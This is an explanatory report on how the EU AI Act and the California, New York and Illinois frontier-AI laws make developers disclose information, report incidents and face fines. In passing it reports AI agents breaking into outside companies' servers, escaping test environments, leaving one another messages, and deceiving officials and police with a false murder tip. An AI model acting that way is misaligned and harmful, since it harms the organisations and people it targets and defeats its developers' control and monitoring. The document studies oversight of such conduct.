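The EU AI Act lets the European Commission question AI developers without declaring an emergency or getting their consent. Its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that place such models on the EU market, took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor.

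The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold that BIS proposed in the United States. A model that took 1.2 × 10^25 operations, like the trillion-parameter one that uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token, is just above the European threshold but well below the one BIS proposed.

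### What developers must record and report

Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation on the model's design, its training process and data, the computation and energy used in training, and the results of their evaluations. Providers must also give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to keep the technical documentation, unless the model is classified as posing systemic risk.

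Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Their providers must test them, including by red-teaming (deliberately trying to trigger unwanted behavior). They must also assess and reduce the risks, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. A provider that did no red-teaming would therefore be breaking the law even if no one had asked for the results.

Under Article 52, a company must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold or will meet it. Developers plan the computation before training starts, so this notice should normally arrive before the model is finished. Officials learn from it that a model is coming, but much less about what the model can do. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also add smaller models to the category, using criteria such as their capabilities,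 their number of users and the tools they can access, according to its question-and-answer page.

Serious incidents are the other thing a provider must report unprompted. The Act defines them by their harm: a death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that breaks into a company's servers and reads some files does not obviously qualify. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to meet the Act's duties, is clearer. Companies that sign it agree to make a first report within a set time of learning that their model was involved:

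- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

As with California's deadline, the five days run from discovery. OpenAI has signed the Code and traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own models on 19 July, so on this timetable its report was due by 24 July. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv story about OpenAI notifying the EU of the hack under the AI Act. A company may give such notice as a precaution, without accepting that the law required it.

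### What the Commission can demand

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the AI Office may request the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55, or any other information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying with the Act. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they say. The scientific panel, a body of independent experts, can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

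Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model directly when the answers to an information request are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks at EU level, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies how far this access can go. The Commission can require a provider to give access to the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and to let testers inspect and change the system's internal state while they interact with it. Testers may be given any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the testers did. These powers are much stronger than the arrangements in Britain and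 the United States, where the developer decides what to hand over. With employee-level access, testers could compare the model they received with the one the company uses internally, which would make it harder for the company to pass off a weaker version.

CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, asked in April for stronger rights of defence in the procedure and better protection for models under evaluation. The final rules require outside experts to keep what they see confidential and maintain security protocols. The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had contracts with the provider or any competitor in the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked with at least one developer.

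Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this process with EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behavior so that the Commission will close an investigation without finding an infringement.

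The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that a company has broken the Act. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the Act, one on evaluations and one on the procedure for fines. A company facing such an order might well argue that neither provision allows the Commission to block a product.

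### Fines for silence and for misleading answers

Article 101, as given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, allows fines for providers that intentionally or negligently fail to comply with an information request, supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or deny access for an evaluation. A provider can be fined for these violations even if its models meet every safety requirement. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

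For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the calculation is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because above that 3% of turnover is higher. The equivalent American fine, for refusing to answer a survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, is at most $10,000.

Article 101 applies the same 3% limit to refusing a request or denying access as it does to breaches of the Act's other duties. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for these two offences, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, which would cut the €600 million to €200 million. This lower figure appears to be a mistake.

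The Commission would rarely impose the maximum. It must consider how serious the conduct was and how long it lasted, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each information request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. The letters of August 2026 therefore also gave the Commission more time to build a case.

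### The Code of Practice and the dialogues before August 2026

The AI Office relied on cooperation during the year when it could not issue fines. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is the best-known company that did not sign. Signatories of the safety and security chapter agree to write a framework for managing systemic risks and to send the AI Office a report on each model that poses such risks around the time they release it.

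Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets the legal duties behind it. Christoph notes that the Commission promised signatories more trust and warned other companies to expect more information requests, and more detailed ones. A company that signs therefore tells the AI Office more now but may get fewer questions later.

The AI Office also held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office still prefers to assess compliance through these dialogues and reserves its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the supervision before August 2026 "very cooperative".

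These conversations influenced which companies received the first compulsory requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told Euractiv that the safety questions had not gone to every provider because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them. On copyright, the Commission wrote to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions. Developers that answered the Commission informally could therefore avoid some formal requests.

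Dialogue worked less well for getting access to models. In May 2026 Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos and more information about it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The Next Web reported that the EU had sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June. Virkkunen had reminded a member of the European Parliament that such requests would "become mandatory" in August (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

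### The requests of August 2026

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that Virkkunen disclosed them in the Euractiv interview two days later, and that a Commission spokesman confirmed the same day that they had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

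Accounts differ on which companies received which questions. Borak's figure of more than 30 covers questions about safety, security and training together. Euractiv gives the same figure for the copyright questions alone and says that only some developers of the most advanced models received safety questions. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Most likely, more than 30 companies had to explain how they follow copyright rules, and a smaller group, which the Commission has not named, also had to answer on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received any questions.

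Virkkunen said the Commission's safety questions covered how companies protect their models and the buildings that house them, so that neither people nor an AI could steal a model. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with the recommendations they receive, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The copyright questions were more routine. Every provider must publish a summary of its training content, and Euractiv had found that many had published very little or nothing. The Commission could check for summaries without asking providers, so it needed answers mainly to find out why a summary was missing or how a company followed the rules in practice.

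According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the safety questions had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that the security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. In August she had emphasized theft. The containment question may have been in the letters from the start, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only six weeks earlier. In Dublin on 14 October she listed security, external evaluation and monitoring, again without naming any company.

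### What "simple request" means

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. The phrase has a settled meaning in EU competition law and under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for answering with false information. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision to make an answer compulsory.

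Neither the AI Act nor the July regulation creates a separate category of simple requests. Under Article 91 of the Act, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. On the text alone, a company that ignored the August letter had already risked a fine.

The Commission seems to be following its older practice anyway. Euractiv described a two-step procedure in which the Commission can send a new request to a company that does not answer, and the company faces a fine for silence only after that second request. Article 91 offers some support for this, since it requires a request to warn of fines for bad answers but doesn't mention fines for giving none. A company fined after ignoring only the first letter could also fairly argue that the letter's title misled it.

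Under either reading, a company that replied with incomplete or misleading information risked the full 3% fine from the first letter onward, so silence was probably safer than a careless answer, at least for the first few weeks.

### The October questions and the replies

In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had broken into other organizations' systems, according to a German wire report of 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The same day, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether models can still be monitored, and AI systems that improve themselves, according to the Commission's page on the panel.

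Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, though the report doesn't establish what was missing. The documents may have left out important facts, or they may have answered questions the AI Office hadn't asked.

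On 24 November, Uuk summarized another report, which said the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. These may be follow-up questions or a fuller account of the October ones. Asking for the number of incidents was a good idea, because a company that had not reported an incident would now have to disclose it or risk a fine for an incomplete answer.

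OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied. In early December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg, "We are currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The AI Office can ask questions and test models without opening proceedings, so the main effect of opening them would be to start the process that can lead to a fine. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a fine or a compulsory evaluation, and the replies remained confidential.

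### Whether the Act covers unreleased models

The dispute over the research exemption will matter most if the Commission tries to fine either company. Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the provider places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model has a similar exception for research and prototypes. A company could argue that the Act did not apply to the research prototype responsible for much of the Hugging Face break-in.

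The Commission may disagree. It told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic were doing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. The Act's introductory recitals provide a basis for this, since they treat some models as placed on the market when a company uses them internally to provide a product or service to others, or in ways that affect people's rights. Using an unreleased model to write the code for commercial products might fit that description, but a hacking test on a prototype that will never be released fits it much less well.

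Another argument is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks a real company's servers is operating in the real world. The Act's definition of such testing weakens this argument. It describes a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, and the agents' escapes were accidents.

The Commission's best argument may be that some duties begin during development. A company must notify the Commission when it learns a model in training will meet the systemic-risk threshold, and Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its release. Bloomberg's sources similarly said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could reply that these duties concern only models they eventually release, which would still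 exclude the prototype.

The problem is less acute for some of the incidents. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on the market for months when it sent the false murder tip to Philadelphia police. The exemption covers testing before a model's release, so it probably would not protect tests on a model that customers were already using. Anthropic would have other defences, including that nobody in the EU was affected.

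Critics of the Commission's approach want different things. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding each case individually was "not enough for legal certainty". If the exemption did cover escaped agents, he said, the Act would need updating, because a capable model is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if the public can't yet buy it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, argued that the law could not be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. The lawyers whose views Constantin relays think the exemption does place testing outside the Act.

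Uuk's reading makes better sense as policy, since otherwise a company would have fewer duties toward the victims of a failed experiment than toward its customers. But courts are reluctant to uphold a large fine based on a contested reading of an exemption, especially if the regulator gave no clear guidance beforehand. The Commission would have a stronger case for punishing a misleading answer to its October questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market, and asking what happened in a test is a reasonable way to find out whether the Act applied to it.

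### Whether the AI Office can use what it receives

According to Virkkunen's answer to the European Parliament, the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds. Shortly before enforcement began, The Next Web put the unit with the new powers at 36 people. By either count, the safety unit has roughly one person for each company that received a request in August, though other staff presumably handle copyright. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

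The office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and on Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who advises it on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission has also been working on the incidents with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Verifying companies' answers is harder than reading them, but a large fine for misleading answers deters lying only if the AI Office has some chance of detecting it. An open letter in November, signed by Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, the letter urged the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about training compute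 and evaluation results.

The AI Office has at least two ways to check a company's answers. It runs a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI developers, and an employee who had seen the real incident records could use it to reveal that an answer was incomplete. The office can also test a model and compare the results with the company's claims. Neither method would easily expose a false account of an old training run. By December, four months after the office gained the power to test models without consent, it had not publicly used that power.

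### Reach over foreign companies

Most frontier developers are American, but the Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Companies based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The threat of a fine is credible for OpenAI and Anthropic because they have European customers and revenue to lose.

The Commission probably has less power over a model that a company keeps out of Europe. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organizations, so it had arguably not placed the model on the EU market. The Commission could probably still ask about the model while checking how Anthropic manages risks, but it would have difficulty insisting on access. This is a serious gap, because companies are most likely to restrict a model in this way when it is unusually dangerous.

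US law could also prevent a developer from giving the Commission access to a model. If the Commission had already had the power to demand access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 during the US export restrictions of June 2026, and had used it, Anthropic would have needed a licence to comply with both governments. Without one, it would presumably have obeyed the US restrictions and told the Commission that its refusal was not voluntary.

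The EU also faces political pressure. President Trump threatened it with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, according to The Next Web. The Commission may have started with a request for documents partly because that is less provocative than a fine. But a company that expects the US government to intervene has less reason to fear the penalty for a poor answer.

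For companies with little business in Europe, the Commission's powers are weaker still. Article 93 gives the Commission the power to restrict models from the European market, although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office could not do so. He added, more persuasively, that a restriction might make little difference if the model remained available on the internet. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights and has no European staff or assets could ignore both the request and the fine, and Europeans could keep downloading its model.

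## State reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have laws that create standing reporting duties for AI developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027. California has little of the European Commission's difficulty in reaching companies abroad, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in the state.

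New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed an amendment that brought the act close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The definitions match almost word for word, which favors the first view, but the deadlines and methods of checking differ considerably.

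### Which developers and models the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS had proposed. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

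Like BIS's proposed rule, the laws cover models that a company never releases. They have no general exemption for a developer's research, so the dispute over OpenAI's prototype in Europe would not arise in the same form.

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model they release, but the main fines apply only to large developers. A startup that spends billions of investors' dollars on training but earns little revenue could therefore ignore the incident deadline without risking those fines.

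New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and a contact person, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. California has no equivalent register.

### What companies publish

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover risks from models used only inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

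The company largely decides what to promise in its framework, and breaking those promises is a violation. This lets the state enforce them without writing technical standards, but it also rewards companies for making vague promises. If a company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so outsiders can at least see when it drops a promise.

By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A limited release counts because "deploy" means making a model available to any third party for use. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 to selected American organizations would therefore have required a public report in California, even if it did not place the model on the EU market.

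Companies may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, so a later investigation could compare it with the redacted one.

### What goes only to the state

Large developers must send their state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. A California company can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the state in writing, but in New York and Illinois the state office must agree to the change.

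Earlier criticism of these reports was about missing evaluation data. The duty to summarize "any assessment" creates another problem, because a company that assesses its internal models less often has less to send. Its framework must still explain how it manages the risks from those models.

New York is best able to correct this. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, including requirements to provide information after an incident. In California, SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) much narrower rulemaking power, mainly to accept federal reporting standards in place of the state's own.

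Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records laws in all three states. California's legislature reasoned that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may pass incident reports to the federal government.

### Which incidents count

Companies have to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

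- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

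Most of the AI agent incidents of 2026 probably fall outside this definition. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no known damage approached $1 billion, so an incident could qualify only if a model deceived its developer. Anthropic's models deceived the State Department and the Philadelphia police, but neither is the developer. The closest case involved OpenAI's agents, which left one another messages and escaped their test environment. OpenAI could still argue that the agents had not deceived it, or that the episode did not increase the risk of a catastrophe.

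California's 15-day deadline therefore probably never began for the Medicare breach. If so, the law, which was written to gather early evidence about dangerous models, missed some of the best evidence of the year. The EU's Code of Practice suits these events better because it has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches.

The deadlines also start at different points. California's starts when the developer, in the law's word, is "discovering" an incident. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois starts once the developer learns enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by continuing to investigate. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger applies in all three states, and a developer meets it by telling an appropriate authority, such as the police.

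### How the three laws differ

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
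| Internal-use summaries | Every 3 months, or a schedule the company chooses | Every 3 months, or a schedule the office accepts | Every 3 months, or a schedule the agency accepts |
| Company disclosure statement | None | Every 2 years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
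| First state report on incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these fines. California's maximum fine equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The EU could fine the larger company up to 3% of its annual revenue. A large developer would probably worry more about the documents and publicity a state lawsuit produced than about the fine.

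### Audits and whistleblowers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may forbid copying.

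The audit covers the framework, the public reports and the internal-use summaries. It does not directly cover the separate section on reporting incidents, though an auditor would presumably examine whether the company follows its own incident procedures. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Officials can request access to the report, but the act allows redactions in their version too, so the auditor may know considerably more than the state does.

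California relies more on insiders. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law bars developers from silencing or punishing covered employees who report violations, or specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to certain managers. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

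SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer who trained a model and noticed a falsified safety report might not qualify. That engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact, so "illusion" seems too strong. But employees who are unsure which statute protects them may not want to risk their careers by reporting.

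Illinois copied most of California's whistleblower protections but left out the rule on proof and the provision for legal fees. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general labor law.

### What California has received so far

California is the only state whose law was in force by early December 2026, and it has disclosed almost nothing about the results. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has a secure portal where companies can file incident reports and internal-use summaries and members of the public can report incidents, but the page gives no figures. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first required report on incidents as due on 1 January 2027.

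The public therefore does not know how many incident reports or summaries have been filed, or whether Cal OES followed up on any of them. The January report will contain only anonymized, combined information. If only one or two companies have filed, the state may have to omit most of the detail to avoid identifying them. Even a report of zero incidents would be informative, given what happened that year.

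California's attorney general does not appear to have announced an enforcement case under SB 53. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its own framework promised for a model with that level of hacking ability. OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The law allowed outsiders to compare OpenAI's conduct with its published promises, but the outcome of such a comparison depends heavily on wording that the company wrote.

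In September, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to develop AI safety rules, two years after he vetoed a tougher bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), include wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, independent testing during and after training, and authority to shut down a model in an emergency. Most of these would probably need new legislation.

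The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends SB 53 as a first step meant to produce evidence for later laws. It also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and build its capacity to verify what companies report. Expertise in such verification is scarce; one of the report's writers has since moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic.

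### How developers lobbied

SB 53 is the much milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first sought changes, then said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

Lawmakers weakened the new bill further in response to opposition, dropping its audit requirement and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. An analysis by the California Assembly describes the bill's approach as "very light-touch". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

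Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, arguing that it would make leading developers' existing practices law and stop competitors from cutting back on them. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The enacted law includes a limited version of that idea, which applies only to incident reporting under federal standards. Trade groups and investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, mostly objected to state-by-state regulation.

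New York lawmakers first passed a version of their bill with a threshold based on training cost, but the final deal replaced much of that text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). After Governor Hochul signed the bill, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support but still asked for a federal law. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had meanwhile begun campaigning against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, who was running for Congress.

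By the time Illinois acted, legislative opposition had nearly disappeared. The House passed the bill 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk. But OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over a separate Illinois bill, supported by OpenAI, that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm if they published safety reports.

Developers probably came to support these laws partly because they had become easy to comply with. According to California's own findings, the major companies were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The laws also gave developers a template for a single national rule, which they prefer to fifty different ones. The November proposals will be a better test of their support, because state-set standards and shutdown orders would burden them much more.

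### Whether federal law could displace the state laws

Congress can pre-empt state law by statute, and a federal agency can do it by regulation if Congress has given it the power, but a president cannot do it alone.

In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump targeted state AI laws indirectly. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States on that list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. An obvious objection to such a standard is that Congress created the commission to regulate communications networks.

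The threat evidently did not stop New York or Illinois. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review noted, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any of the three laws. In April 2026 it moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, against Colorado, but that case concerned a law on discrimination by AI systems.

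Without a federal statute, the federal government would probably argue that the state laws burden interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* upheld California's rules on pork from pigs raised in other states. Filing reports seems to be a lighter burden on out-of-state businesses than rebuilding farms. New York further reduced its risk of a successful challenge by applying its act only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

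Congress is the more serious threat to these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, and supporters of the ban failed to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill that December. The White House sent Congress recommendations for a pre-emption law in March 2026, but Congress had not passed one by early December. Lawmakers estimated that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so such a law would remove duties that cover much of the industry.

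SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. All three laws let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an approved federal standard that is at least as strict, which can be a guidance document instead of a binding rule. If the White House task force published voluntary reporting standards, a state could approve them, and a company that chose to follow them would break state law if it then failed to comply. New York would still get copies of the reports, but California might not.

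### Compelled disclosure as compelled speech

The December order also directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The First Amendment protects the right not to speak, including for companies, but courts are more lenient with laws requiring factual disclosures about a product. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can generally require a business to give customers factual, uncontroversial information if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

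The most relevant precedent concerns a California social media law, AB 587. It required large platforms to report to the attorney general on how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and other disputed categories, and the attorney general had to publish the reports. X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies express opinions on politically charged questions. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

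xAI brought a similar claim in December 2025 against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. It argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued, and no final ruling appears to have followed. A list of data sources is much closer to ordinary product information than a definition of hate speech, so xAI has a harder case than X Corp. did.

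No developer appears to have brought such a challenge against the three frontier laws. In California and New York, the most likely target would be the published frameworks, because a company has to explain what it considers a catastrophic risk and how it judges one. However, the company can explain this in its own terms, and engineering procedures are less politically divisive than content moderation. Illinois's law may be more vulnerable because it requires a company to post an auditor's criticism on its own website. In 2015, another federal appeals court ruled for manufacturers who objected to having to state on their websites that their products had not been found to be "conflict free".

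A confidential incident report is easier to defend because the company does not have to deliver a message to the public or endorse anyone's opinion, and the state can point to a practical use for the information in responding to a danger. Governments also rely on private reports to collect taxes and investigate accidents. A judge would have trouble suggesting a much milder requirement that still achieved California's aim, since the law asks only for a date and a short, plain statement.

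The First Amendment can still apply to a report that is kept confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, weeks before the X Corp. decision, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Those assessments were also confidential, but the court said this did not make the First Amendment irrelevant when the state was forcing businesses to create them. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court similarly struck down California's confidential collection of charities' donor lists, though that case concerned freedom of association.

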